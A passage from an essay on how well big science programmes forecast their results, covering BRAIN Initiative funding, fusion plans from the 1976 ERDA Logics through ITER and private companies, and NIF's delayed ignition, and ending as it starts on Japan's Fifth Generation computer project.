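| 2024 | 500 | 402 | 172 |
| 2025 | 500 | 321 | 91 |
| 2026 | none | 429 | 195 |

From FY2022 to FY2025 the Initiative received $2.02 billion, slightly more than the $2 billion requested. A shortage of money therefore can't explain much of what it failed to achieve, although the timing was bad. The 2016 Cures Act set a different sum for each year in advance. When its contribution jumped in FY2023, Congress cut the Initiative's regular budget by $238 million. The Cures money then fell on schedule, but Congress left the regular budget at its new low level. By FY2025 the programme had 64% of what the planners had wanted, in the years when they expected the discoveries.

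SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that funding recovered to $429 million in FY2026. Almost all of the increase came from a last scheduled rise in Cures Act money, and the Act's funding ended with that fiscal year. In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for FY2027 to fill the gap, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*.

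As this record shows, an announced budget is a poor guide to yearly funding even when the total turns out to be right. A forecaster who assumed the FY2023 budget would continue would have predicted more than twice the actual FY2025 budget.

### Forecasts of tools and forecasts of understanding

The planners said the programme's most important outcome would be Goal 7, "a comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function". No such understanding existed when the plan ended in September 2025.

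Goal 7 forecasts understanding, whereas the million-neuron forecast concerns tool capacity. Outsiders can check a forecast of tool capacity by counting the neurons recorded or cells catalogued, but people can disagree indefinitely about whether scientists have reached a predicted understanding. The 2014 plan shows how hard it is to forecast understanding. Goal 7's milestones for the first five years are combinations of tools, such as recording and stimulating the same neurons in one experiment. For the full ten years, the only milestone in the plan is that researchers would apply the tools to fundamental questions. The theory chapter goes further, with a five-year list that includes a mechanistic account of how the brain starts, controls, orders and stops movements. The deadline was FY2020, but the plan gives no test for whether scientists had met it.

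Tool forecasts also have more ways to come true. Electrodes, voltage sensors or a new microscope could each have made it possible to record a million neurons. The plan lists more than a dozen measures of recording technology and warns that no single technique will do well on all of them. That was sensible engineering advice, but with so many measures, some technique will nearly always be setting a record on one of them. A forecaster should therefore judge the Initiative by the measures it named in advance and the conditions attached to them.

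Understanding the brain takes both tools and a theory that makes sense of what they record. The light beads experiments show how far recording is from understanding. The million-neuron recording lasted nine minutes, and the mouse received no stimulus. The scientific findings came from the smaller recording, in which the team brushed the mouse's whiskers and showed it moving stripes. Neurons that responded to touch, sight or the animal's own movements were spread over many regions, and the response to a movement took about 1.7 seconds to spread from the earliest neurons to the latest. These useful observations describe what the neurons do but don't explain how the mouse perceives or decides anything.

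The Initiative has since described its aims more modestly. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience*, by Bader, Bingham and colleagues, all NIH staff, gives its primary goal as enabling neuroscience broadly. This is a slight change of goal, because although the programme's name had always put tools first, the planners in 2014 treated the tools as a means to Goal 7.

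The plan never properly included treatments. The working group expected them "in the longer term" and gave no date. It estimated that taking a single new implant through regulatory approval might cost $100 million to $200 million, but it left that cost out of its budget and looked to industry and other funders to share it. Anyone who expected cures by 2025 because of the launch was therefore relying on a step the planners had not budgeted for. In 2013, the launch was reasonable evidence that better recording tools were coming, with a likelihood ratio perhaps a little above 2. For a new treatment within ten years, the ratio was probably close to 1.

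### Papers as a substitute measure

Bader and colleagues tried to measure what the Initiative's research on brain circuits had achieved. This research cost about $1 billion from 2014 to 2023 and was the part of the programme that came closest to pursuing Goal 7. They compared the circuit grants with 127 ordinary NIH grants, the kind a single laboratory applies for on its own topic.

The large team grants did best. A typical one produced 25 papers with 669 citations in total, compared with 9 papers and 191 citations for an ordinary grant. The team grants also had a higher relative citation ratio (2.6, compared with 1.1 for ordinary grants). This ratio compares a paper's citations with those of papers on similar topics from the same year, and 1.0 is typical. The Initiative's smaller single-project grants produced fewer papers (4) and citations (48) than ordinary grants, but had a higher ratio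 (1.7).

The team grants were also more expensive, at a median of $2.9 million a year against $0.6 million for the small projects, so they would be expected to produce more papers. Many of the grants were still running when the count stopped in 2023, which makes the newer ones look worse than they are. The comparison was also uncontrolled. The large grants went to teams that had won a demanding competition and might have done well with any funding. The ordinary grants also covered work on molecules, cells and diseases, where citation habits differ.

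The bigger problem is that citations measure whether other scientists found a paper useful. A field can produce many well-cited papers about circuits without coming any closer to explaining the mind. Bader and colleagues concede that these measures are incomplete. The measures are evidence that the Initiative funded good science, but they don't measure progress toward Goal 7.

### The next ten years

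In November 2025, just after the first plan ran out, the Initiative published a road map for the next decade. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers 'dream big' amid shifts in leadership, funding* describes four priorities: joining up the Initiative's databases, informing precise therapies for faulty circuits, understanding the human brain, and linking neuroscience with artificial intelligence. The road map grew out of an internal survey of about 100 people who work for the Initiative, whom Ngai asked to "dream big", whereas outside neuroscientists had chaired the groups behind the earlier plans.

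Only the database goal is easy to check. The data now fill nearly 12 petabytes in nine separate archives, and in 2035 anyone can test whether a single search reaches all of them. The therapy goal is hard to score because it names no disease or number of patients, and almost any finding can "inform" a therapy. The human goal includes support for first trials of new devices in people. Those trials can be counted, but this part of the goal is easy to meet because such trials have already begun.

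J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, called the road map thoughtful and scientifically reasonable but complained, "It doesn't give you something to argue with." The 2014 plan did, because a critic could say that 10 million neurons was too many or that 2025 was too soon, and could later be proved wrong. Joshua Sanes, a Harvard biologist who helped write that plan, guesses that the United States won't achieve the new goals in ten years if politics continues on its present course. It will be hard to tell whether he was right about three of the four goals.

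## Magnetic fusion: from the 1976 plan to ITER and private companies

Magnetic fusion research aims to generate power by fusing light atomic nuclei in a plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas that magnets hold in place. Most experiments use a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by magnetic coils, and the usual fuel is a mix of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Planners have forecast dates for a fusion power plant for half a century, so the field has a much longer record of forecasts than either brain programme.

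### What a fusion machine has to do

The plasma has to be dense enough for nuclei to meet often, hot enough for them to fuse when they do (about 100 million degrees or more), and well enough insulated to keep its heat. Physicists measure the insulation by the energy confinement time, the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat leaks out. Multiplying density, temperature and confinement time gives the triple product, a common score for fusion experiments. It helps to predict the energy gain, Q, which is the fusion power a machine produces divided by the heating power put into the plasma. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains how these quantities are related and compiles the values that a broad range of experiments have reached.

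A rough calculation connects the two. About a fifth of the energy from each deuterium–tritium reaction goes into charged particles that stay in the plasma and heat it, and neutrons carry away the rest. If a machine produces fusion power P, the plasma receives 0.2P from these particles and P/Q from outside, and in steady running the total has to match the heat leaking out. At a fixed temperature, the triple product needed is then proportional to 1 / (0.2 + 1/Q). Going from Q = 1, where the machine only breaks even, to Q = 10 takes a triple product four times as large. A plasma that needs no outside heating at all takes six times as much. (The calculation ignores the energy that the plasma loses as radiation.)

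### Dates that came with a price list

The American plan of 1976 is unusual because it gave several dates, each with a budget. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the US agency then in charge of fusion, set out five funding paths, called Logics, in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). Each path except the first led to a demonstration reactor, a prototype power station.

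| Funding path | Demonstration reactor | Cost from FY1978, $ billion in 1978 prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | No total |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | About 1993 | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Between Logics II and IV, going faster was cheaper overall, because the government would pay the programme's running costs for fewer years. Logic III, which the planners worked out in most detail, called for a series of large tokamaks, starting with the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) in 1981. A machine to test ignition or prototype power production would follow in 1985, an experimental power reactor in 1991 and the demonstration reactor in 1998.

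The planners also estimated how much physics results could shift these dates. On the Logic III budget, they expected a tokamak demonstration reactor to operate in 1995 if early results were good and in 2005 if they were poor. Quoting only "1998" from the plan leaves out both this range and the budget the date assumed.

### An Act with dates and no money

Four years later, Congress turned the reference date into a national goal. The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* called for a "fusion engineering device" by 1990 at the latest and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. The device had to achieve at least a burning plasma, which is kept hot mostly by fusion reactions. The Department of Energy had opposed an earlier bill from Representative Mike McCormack as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program*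 (1980). In *Statement on Signing H.R. 6308 Into Law*, Carter (1980) described the goal as successful operation of a demonstration plant by 2000 and spoke of "considerable confidence" that scientists could achieve controlled fusion.

The legislators stated that money, not technical barriers, was limiting progress. They wrote that an accelerated programme would need funding to double within seven years, with increases of 25% in both FY1982 and FY1983. But the Act authorised funding only for FY1981, at whatever amount that year's ordinary energy legislation allowed, so later Congresses were free to ignore the doubling.

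Nobody built the engineering device by 1990 or the demonstration plant by 2000. In terms of the five steps, the Act announced a milestone and a benefit but promised no money. Forecasters should have given it a likelihood ratio barely above 1 as evidence for a fusion plant by 2000, even though a president had signed it into law.

### Was fusion late because nobody paid for it?

Fusion researchers often defend their record with a chart that shows actual US spending far below the 1976 budget curves. They are right about the shortfall. According to a US development plan from 1990, the country had by then spent about $11 billion on fusion since the programme began, in 1990 prices, while ERDA's whole programme would have cost about $36 billion.

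Logic III called for nearly $9 billion in 1978 prices between FY1978 and FY1990. Consumer prices doubled over that period, so this is about $18 billion in 1990 prices. Actual spending was at most about 60% of that. Even Logic II, which planned a reactor for 2005, called for about $11.5 billion over those thirteen years, slightly more than the country had spent in the programme's whole history.

The 1990 planners moved the demonstration plant to 2020, thirty years away. They wanted annual funding to reach about $600 million by the mid-1990s, but Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third in FY1996.

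The 1998 date depended on funding that the programme did not receive, and the planners had warned that on a low enough budget a practical system might never exist. This is good evidence that they were honest. It is weaker evidence that full funding would have produced a reactor in 1998, because the only large tokamak in the planned sequence that the government built was also late. ERDA scheduled TFTR to run in mid-1981, but it produced its first plasma in December 1982. It first burned a deuterium–tritium mix in 1993, though tight budgets probably explain part of that delay.

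Much of the remaining work was also engineering that nobody had tried. The planners listed 21 things a demonstration reactor would need, and 17 were engineering problems, including materials and the handling of tritium. Fifty years later, fusion companies still name neutron-resistant materials and tritium supply among their main long-term challenges. More money would have let engineers start on these problems sooner, but nobody knows how long the solutions would have taken.

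The defence therefore explains why the date was missed, but it does not make the date a good forecast. To estimate the chance of a reactor in 1998, a forecaster in 1976 had to multiply the probability that Congress would pay for Logic III by the probability that the machines would then work on schedule. If each was one in three, which seems generous in hindsight for the first, the chance was about 11%.

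### ITER: money, and still late

ITER, a large tokamak under construction at Cadarache in southern France, is a better test of what funding can achieve, because governments committed to it and have kept paying. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The machine is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating (Q = 10), but it won't generate electricity.

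The ITER members' agreement took effect in October 2007. The project's first target for producing energy was 2020, and the target is now 2039, according to The Daily Climate's *Delays and cost overruns challenge nuclear fusion project*, a summary of a Guardian report. The schedule has changed three times.

| Schedule set in | Machine starts up | Energy from deuterium–tritium fuel | Years left to wait for that energy |
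| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 2016 | About 2020 | 13 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2035 | 2039 | 15 |

After seventeen years of work on ITER, the expected wait for fusion energy was two years longer than at the start. Between the 2016 and 2024 schedules, the start-up date slipped by ten years, but the date for burning deuterium-tritium fuel slipped by four. The start-up dates are not directly comparable, because the 2016 schedule allowed for a brief early test with an incomplete machine, which the 2024 schedule replaces with research on a more complete one.

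European auditors warned in 2014 that ITER was at least 30 months late and that the 2010 construction estimate of €6.6 billion was at risk (Research Professional News, 2014). By 2018 they had found a 15-year delay and an 82% rise in construction costs over the 2010 estimate (Research Professional News, 2018).

In its 2025 report on the EU's joint undertakings, the European Court of Auditors put the cost of everything Europe has to deliver to ITER at €25.8 billion in 2024 prices, up from €21.6 billion a year earlier in the same prices. The auditors attribute the increase mainly to the new schedule. The €25.8 billion isn't directly comparable with the €6.6 billion, which covers only construction and uses older prices. But The Daily Climate's figure of $25 billion for the whole project is hard to reconcile with a higher cost for Europe alone.

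The auditors also found legal problems with the new dates. The ITER agreement expires in 2042, three years after the machine is due to burn deuterium–tritium fuel. The ITER Council, which represents the members, can extend it to 2052, but the new plan runs until 2059. France's licensing decree requires the reactor to be operating before April 2037, about two years after the planned start. The Council took note of the 2024 schedule and let managers work to it, but did not formally approve it.

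Some of the delay came from making things no one had made before. Workers installed the first of the nine modules that form the tokamak's core in May 2022 and had to remove it 14 months later for repair, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Assembling that module had taken 18 months, but the next took just over six because the teams had learned how to do it.

ITER's builders had installed six of the nine tokamak modules by 28 July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to the ITER Organization's *Two-thirds of ITER tokamak core now in place* (2026). Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that they installed the seventh on 25 and 26 November, between two others with less than 5 cm of clearance on each side, and that the last two are due by about the second quarter of 2027. This lead should raise a forecaster's confidence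 that the machine will start in the mid-2030s, but it is measured against the 2024 schedule, which had already added ten years.

ITER weakens the argument that fusion lacked only money. Although its seven members made long-term commitments, its schedule slipped by a year for every year they worked. But a single well-funded national programme might have moved faster than ITER, which splits manufacturing among its members so that each gains the know-how.

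### Private companies and their dates

Since about 2021, investors have put large sums into companies that promise fusion power sooner. They raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, for a total of $14.24 billion over six years, according to a survey by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, summarised in World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). The year before, they had raised $2.64 billion (World Nuclear News, *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*, 2025). Only 48% of the 56 companies in the 2026 survey work on magnetic confinement, so much of the money is going to other methods.

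Of those 56 companies, 71% expect a fusion plant to deliver power to the grid "by the 2030s", a forecast that is hard to score because 2030 and 2039 would both count. In the 2022 survey, about three in four expected power during the 2030s, so the expected date has hardly moved in four years. This is consistent with the companies being on course, but a date is easy to keep while it is still several years off. The group surveyed has also changed, with six companies joining the latest survey and three withdrawing (Nuclear Industry Association, 2026), and companies that give up no longer report a date.

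Some companies have given dates that can be checked sooner. Helion Energy, which has agreed to sell electricity to Microsoft from 2028, said in 2021 that its Polaris machine would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but it did not do so that year. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has a supply deal with Google, first aimed for net energy from its SPARC tokamak in 2025 and later moved that to 2027. These delays are shorter than ITER's, but they added two or more years to plans of only three to seven years.

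The supply contracts are better evidence than the survey, but only to the extent that the seller loses something by missing the date, because a buyer that pays on delivery risks very little by signing.

The money also falls well short of what the companies say they need. They estimate that reaching commercial power will cost between $100 million and $10.9 billion each, averaging about $2.7 billion, according to 郭 (2026), in *全球核聚变产业一年融资近45亿美元，加速筹备商业化*, a Chinese report on the same survey. The $14.24 billion averages about $250 million for each of the 56 companies, less than a tenth of the average need. A few companies have raised far more, so the leaders may be fully funded while most of the field is not. Stanciuc (2026), in *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*, counted 17 companies above $100 million in June and noted that none had yet proved that commercial-scale generation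 works.

### "Always 30 years away"

The Fusion Industry Association argued in its *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report* that fusion is no longer a dream "perennially deferred". In 2023, three researchers tested the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away. They searched academic databases and found 45 texts from 1985 to 2022 that stated how long fusion would take, taking the midpoint of any range. They separated forecasts of the first plant to feed the grid from forecasts of the first commercial plant, then fitted both straight lines and curves to the results.

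They summarised the typical forecast for first power at ten-year intervals. Adding the predicted wait to the year of the forecast gives the date it implied.

| Forecast made in | Years away | Implied date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

If forecasters knew the true date, the wait they quote would shrink by ten years every decade. In the straight-line fits, it shrinks by only 2.5 to 4.3 years per decade, so the expected date moved later by roughly six to seven and a half years each decade. The researchers report slopes of −0.43 a year for first power and −0.25 for commercial plants, but their text swaps the two, giving 2.5 years per decade for first power and 4.3 for commercial plants. The conclusion is the same either way, because both figures are less than half of ten.

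The researchers took the shrinking waits as proof against the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. The joke is literally wrong, since the forecast waits have changed, but the 1993 forecasts were further off than it suggests. They implied a plant in about 2012, and forecasts made ten years later moved that date by 19 years, to about 2031.

The last two rows look much better. Between 2013 and 2023 the expected wait fell by ten years, so the forecast date stayed the same. The shift coincided with the growth of private companies. The researchers couldn't tell whether the companies had caused the optimism or benefited from it, and they noted that expectations had begun to improve before most of the private money arrived. Private money could shorten the expected wait by speeding up the work or by paying more people to be optimistic in public.

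These figures are rough. The search was not systematic, the texts range from technical assessments to magazine articles, and some writers were repeating other people's estimates. The figures also appear to be points on a fitted curve, and the most recent part of that curve depends heavily on a few texts. A plant in 2041 would open only two years after ITER first burns deuterium–tritium fuel, so the current forecast depends on someone building a plant without waiting for ITER's results.

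### What the machines measured

The experiments improved much faster than the forecasts did. The best triple product in a tokamak rose several thousandfold between the Soviet machines of the late 1960s and the machines of the mid-1990s. In 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, reached a Q of about two-thirds. By the rough formula above, its triple product was about one-sixth of what Q = 10 requires.

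No tokamak has closed that gap, though a laser experiment passed Q = 1 in 2022. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists TFTR's 1996 result as the tokamak record for the triple product and JET's 1997 result as the record for Q. JET set records for total energy in a single run in 2021 (59 megajoules) and 2023 (69 megajoules), but at a Q of 0.33 and 0.37. Its operators were preparing for ITER rather than trying to beat the 1997 Q.

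If ITER reaches Q = 10 in 2039, the last sixfold rise in the triple product will have taken 42 years, after a rise of several thousandfold in under thirty years. Progress slowed mostly because a bigger plasma holds its heat longer, so each improvement called for a bigger machine, until the next one cost billions and needed an international treaty. Anyone who extended the triple-product trend in 1996 would have expected Q = 10 within a few years. The physics was going well, but by then progress was limited by the ability to pay for and build the next machine.

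Commonwealth and some others hope to escape this with stronger magnets, which can confine a plasma as well in a much smaller tokamak. That is a sound reason to expect them to move faster than ITER, but most published measurements from private machines are far from breakeven, which requires a triple product of about 10²¹ keV s/m³. Tokamak Energy's ST40 has reached 6.3 × 10¹⁸, about 160 times less. In General Fusion's best compression test, heat leaked out of the electrons faster than the machine could squeeze the plasma, and the temperature of the nuclei rose only from 600 to 629 electronvolts, whereas a deuterium–tritium plasma needs 10,000 or more.

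Hsu works for an investment firm, Lowercarbon Capital, but the authors took their data from peer-reviewed publications, and the results are not favorable to the companies. They also warn that temperature can't make up for the other two quantities, so a high triple product at the wrong temperature doesn't mean a high Q. TFTR set its triple product record at an unusually high temperature, and a year later JET got more fusion energy for its heating power with a lower triple product. Commonwealth raised $863 million, more than any other company in the latest survey, but it had no triple product in 2025 because it was still building SPARC.

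## The National Ignition Facility: built, funded and ten years late

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California is a stadium-sized laser that physicists use to crush and burn tiny capsules of fusion fuel. Its sponsors planned to ignite the fuel by the end of September 2012, but the physicists didn't achieve ignition until December 2022. Supporters of magnetic fusion can blame Congress for some of their missed dates. At NIF, the government paid for the machine and the machine worked, so the delay came in getting from a working laser to ignition.

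The Department of Energy wanted the National Ignition Facility mainly to study the physics of nuclear weapons after the United States stopped testing them, not to develop a source of electricity. The department expected about 85% of the experiments to concern weapons physics, according to *National Ignition Facility* (2000), a report by the GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress.

### How laser fusion works

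Laser fusion uses much denser fuel than a tokamak and burns it before it has time to fly apart. NIF's 192 beams enter a gold cylinder smaller than a dime, called a hohlraum, and heat its inner wall until it gives off X-rays. The cylinder holds a peppercorn-sized capsule with a frozen layer of deuterium and tritium around a little gas of the same mix. The X-rays blow off the capsule's outer shell, the ablator, and the recoil drives the rest inward, much as exhaust drives a rocket.

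If the implosion is fast and even enough, the centre becomes hot enough for fusion to start. As in a tokamak, the reactions produce charged helium nuclei (alpha particles) that heat the fuel around them. This alpha heating spreads the burn outward from the centre, and the burn lasts about 10 trillionths of a second.

Target gain is the laser version of Q, the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. The managers of the ignition effort defined ignition as a target gain of at least 1. Target gain excludes the energy the laser consumes, which is much larger than the energy that reaches the target.

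The implosion has to be extremely even. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a later audit, reports that the capsule must shrink about 40,000-fold. If that refers to volume, the radius shrinks about 34-fold. If one side of the shell moved inward 1% faster than the rest, it would travel farther by about 1% of the starting radius. That is a third of the final radius, so the fuel would no longer be close to a sphere.

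### Seven years late before the first attempt

In 1995 the department approved a laser that would cost $2.1 billion, including supporting research, and be ready in 2002. By June 2000 it expected the laser to cost $3.3 billion and be ready in 2008. GAO thought $3.9 billion was more realistic, because the department had left out the costs of developing targets and of work at other laboratories. GAO blamed an inadequate budget, poor management and weak oversight. It also found that Livermore's former laser director had assured Congress that the project was on schedule while receiving briefings about serious problems. Construction finished in March 2009, and a later GAO report gives the cost as $3.5 billion.

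Livermore first expected ignition by 2003, but by 2000 the expected date had slipped to 2010. In 2005 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's weapons agency, organised the remaining work as the National Ignition Campaign, with a budget of $1.6 billion and an end date of September 2011. Within three years the budget had passed $2 billion and the end date had moved to September 2012.

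Independent scientists had doubted the schedule from the start of the campaign. Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues (2005), in *NIF Ignition*, reviewed the plan for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, and judged that success in the first attempts in 2010, "while possible, is unlikely". The target had only a thin margin in the simulations, so small unfavourable changes in a few quantities would prevent ignition. In 2009, after four more years of research, JASON still judged success in 2010 unlikely.

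### 84 milestones out of 86

The campaign ended on 30 September 2012 without ignition. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Campaign Program Completion Report* (2012), the teams had completed 84 of their 86 main milestones. A forecaster who counted milestones would have scored the campaign at 98%, although the two missed were limited alpha heating and ignition. NNSA had moved another milestone, labelled 5 megajoules (MJ), out of the campaign during its final year.

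The best implosions released about 2.5 kilojoules of fusion energy. Ignition required matching the 1.8 megajoules the laser could deliver, so the output was about one seven-hundredth of what was needed. Other measurements were much closer to their design values. The pressure at the centre of the capsule reached about 40% of its design value, and the fuel's areal density (density multiplied by thickness, which determines how well the fuel traps alpha particles) reached about 85%.

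Both descriptions are accurate, because alpha heating is self-reinforcing. Below the threshold, extra pressure produces a little more fusion, but near it the extra fusion heats more fuel, which also fuses, and the output can rise many times over. The 700-fold gap in energy therefore made NIF look further from ignition than it was, while the gap in pressure gave little indication of how hard it would be to close the remaining factor of two or three.

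### Why the simulations were wrong

Designers had chosen the target using computer simulations, the best of which had predicted ignition or at least substantial alpha heating. That July, *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised the views of outside experts, who found three main problems.

The X-rays drove the capsule less efficiently than expected. To make the simulations match the measured implosions, modellers had to adjust the X-ray drive by up to 60%, using a correction that changed during the pulse and had no basis in theory. A better description of the ablator material cut the correction to about 20%, still a large unexplained error.

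The ablator also mixed into the fuel. Small bumps on the capsule's surface grow as the shell accelerates, and they can push shell material into the centre, where it radiates heat away. The design called for an implosion speed of 370 kilometres per second, but fusion output fell sharply above 300, where the fuel carries only about two-thirds as much kinetic energy. The designers had assumed that the X-rays could strip the ablator down to 0.28 milligrams before mixing became a problem, but it became one at 0.40. About 300 nanograms of ablator in the core, less than a thousandth of the remaining shell, was enough to spoil the shot.

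The third problem was asymmetry, with extra fuel piling up at the poles of the capsule. The final review of the campaign, which Nuclear News (2013) summarised, listed four requirements: speed, shape, low mixing and a low adiabat (roughly, little heating of the fuel before it is fully compressed). Over many shots the teams met or nearly met each requirement, but never all four at once.

Nobody could have checked the simulations properly beforehand, since NIF was to be nearly 60 times as powerful as any earlier laser. The errors also tended to be optimistic, because an implosion can lose energy through scattered light, mixing or a lopsided shape, and a model that omits any of these will overestimate performance. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said that the physicist John Nuckolls had used a one-dimensional model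 some sixty years earlier to estimate that about 1,000 joules of laser light would be enough. The laboratory eventually needed two million joules.

### Neither the money nor the laser

The campaign got more money than its planners first requested. The laser reached its full design energy and power in July 2012, and Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* reported that it was by then firing at 2 MJ. The shot that achieved ignition ten years later used 2.05 MJ. The extra laser energy helped, but in 2012 NIF already had almost as much as it needed.

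Windridge (2018), in *Nuclear fusion*, argued that political will and funding had not matched the ambitions of fusion researchers, and that this had delayed both NIF and ITER. That may explain some of the wait for the laser, but it doesn't fit the campaign. After 2009, progress was limited by how little researchers knew about the way real capsules implode, which they could learn only by firing shots and measuring them. By December 2012 NIF had carried out only 37 implosions with frozen fuel. JASON had asked for more computing time in 2005, and more simulation might have helped a little, but the programs were missing some of the physics.

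A deadline was also a poor fit for this kind of work. After the deadline passed without ignition, NNSA cut ignition to 40% of planned shots for 2013 and gave more of the laser's time to weapons physics and improving the models, according to *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012), an Optics.org article on the agency's report to Congress.

### Ignition

The targets improved in the decade after the campaign. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025) attributes this first to diamond capsules, which outperformed plastic ones of about the same size, and then to larger diamond capsules, which brought the biggest gains. Physicists had also nearly doubled the rate of shots by 2016 and improved their instruments. Long before 2022, Livermore had included high-density carbon, a form of diamond, in the target for a proposed power plant that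 the National Academies reviewed around the end of the campaign.

The figures for 2013 onwards come from *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024), and the gains are simple divisions.

| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Target gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of the campaign, to 2012 | Up to 1.8 | 0.0025 | About 0.001 |
| 2013 | 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| August 2021 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
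| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |

Progress was slow for years and then very fast. In October 2018, according to Windridge, output was still less than a thirtieth of what ignition required. Less than three years later, it was about 70%.

Wurzel and Hsu report that by May 2024 Livermore had announced four more ignition shots after its first success, with gains of up to about 2.4. A shot in February 2024 released 5.2 MJ, a record at the time, according to *Driver at 10 MJ and 1 shot/30min for inertial confinement fusion* (2024). That exceeded the 5 MJ milestone that NNSA had dropped from the campaign.

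None of this is close to a power plant. The AMPS paper puts NIF's facility gain, which counts the energy the whole laser system uses, at 0.016. At that gain, a shot that produced 3 to 5 MJ used roughly 200 to 325 MJ. A plant would need a target gain of 30 to 100. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013), which covered the power-plant design, says a plant might also need as many as a million targets a day. In 2012 NIF could fire a little over 50 high-energy shots a year. Livermore had nonetheless announced in 2010 that a demonstration reactor would start up in the 2020s. Anyone who relied on that plan was counting on much higher gain and a much faster shot rate, as well as on ignition arriving on time.

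The weapons programme has got more of its promised benefit. The December 2022 shot tested whether weapon components could survive a blast of neutrons, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023). In Crandall's view, even the 2012 failure was useful because it made weapons scientists more cautious about trusting their codes.

### What a forecaster should have believed

In 2009 the laser was finished and, according to Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016), NIF's proponents were offering "virtual assurances of ignition." The laser's completion was good evidence that experiments would begin, but it didn't test the simulations. The ignition date had already slipped by nine years, and the most independent reviewers thought an early success unlikely. A forecaster could fairly have given ignition perhaps a 20–25% chance by September 2012 and a better than even chance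 eventually.

By 2013 forecasters risked lowering their estimates too far because NIF had missed its deadline. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 60% chance that NIF could ever ignite and, if it could, a 25% chance that it would do so by the deadline. The probability of a miss was then 75% if NIF was capable and 100% if it wasn't, so the miss alone should have lowered the 60% to about 53%. The drop should have been larger for forecasters who had trusted the proponents more. One who had put the chance of meeting the deadline at 95% instead of 25% would have had to go from 60% to 7%.

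The measurements gave further reason for doubt but were not conclusive. Crandall's reviewers all thought ignition in 2012 unlikely, yet several were optimistic about the next few years. The National Research Council panel was more accurate in judging that ignition by NIF's method was "not likely in the next several years". A separate committee of the National Academies added that missing the deadline did not lessen the long-term prospects for fusion energy from this approach. A forecaster who combined these views might have put the chance of ignition by the end of 2022 at about one in three.

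By 2016 NNSA had become less confident. It wrote that the question was whether NIF could ignite in its current configuration, not when, and set itself a new goal of working out the answer by 2020. This replaced the goal of achieving ignition with one that NNSA could also meet by finding ignition impossible. Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, had predicted in 1995 that plasma instabilities and magnetic fields would prevent the even implosions ignition needs. He now said he had been vindicated. He was right that instabilities would cause trouble but wrong that they would prevent ignition. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* later exaggerated NNSA's doubts, stating that the department had concluded that energy gain at NIF was impossible, when its reviewers had left the question open.

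The August 2021 shot should have changed minds quickly. NIF needed only about 1.4 times as much fusion energy to match the laser, and because the fuel was now heating itself, a small improvement in the implosion could supply it. Two follow-up shots were evidence against this, yielding only 0.70 and 0.43 MJ. *Cloud and Microjet Mix* (McCall, 2022) noted these results and still called ignition "elusive". But such a wide spread between similar shots also suggested that small flaws were deciding the result, so a few more attempts with better capsules could be expected to succeed. A forecast of at least a 60% chance of success within three years seems right.

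NNSA officials were more pessimistic. In December 2021, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021), the agency still believed that NIF as built would not achieve the breakthrough, but the facility did so less than a year later.

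## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the US Strategic Computing Initiative

Japan launched its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982, and the US Defense Department followed in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Both projects tried to build computers that could reason. Computers have since gained much of that ability, but mostly through methods other than the ones these projects pursued. NIF, by contrast, reached its goal ten years late, using the approach its physicists had chosen.

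### The Japanese bet

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted to boost the country's computer industry. Engineers counted four generations of computers by their hardware, beginning with vacuum tubes and then transistors, and MITI proposed a fifth that would process knowledge as well as numbers. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the project aimed to build large parallel computers and apply them to artificial intelligence, with logic programming as the basis. A new Tokyo laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), led the work. It started with about forty engineers, all under 35, on three-year loans from computer companies.

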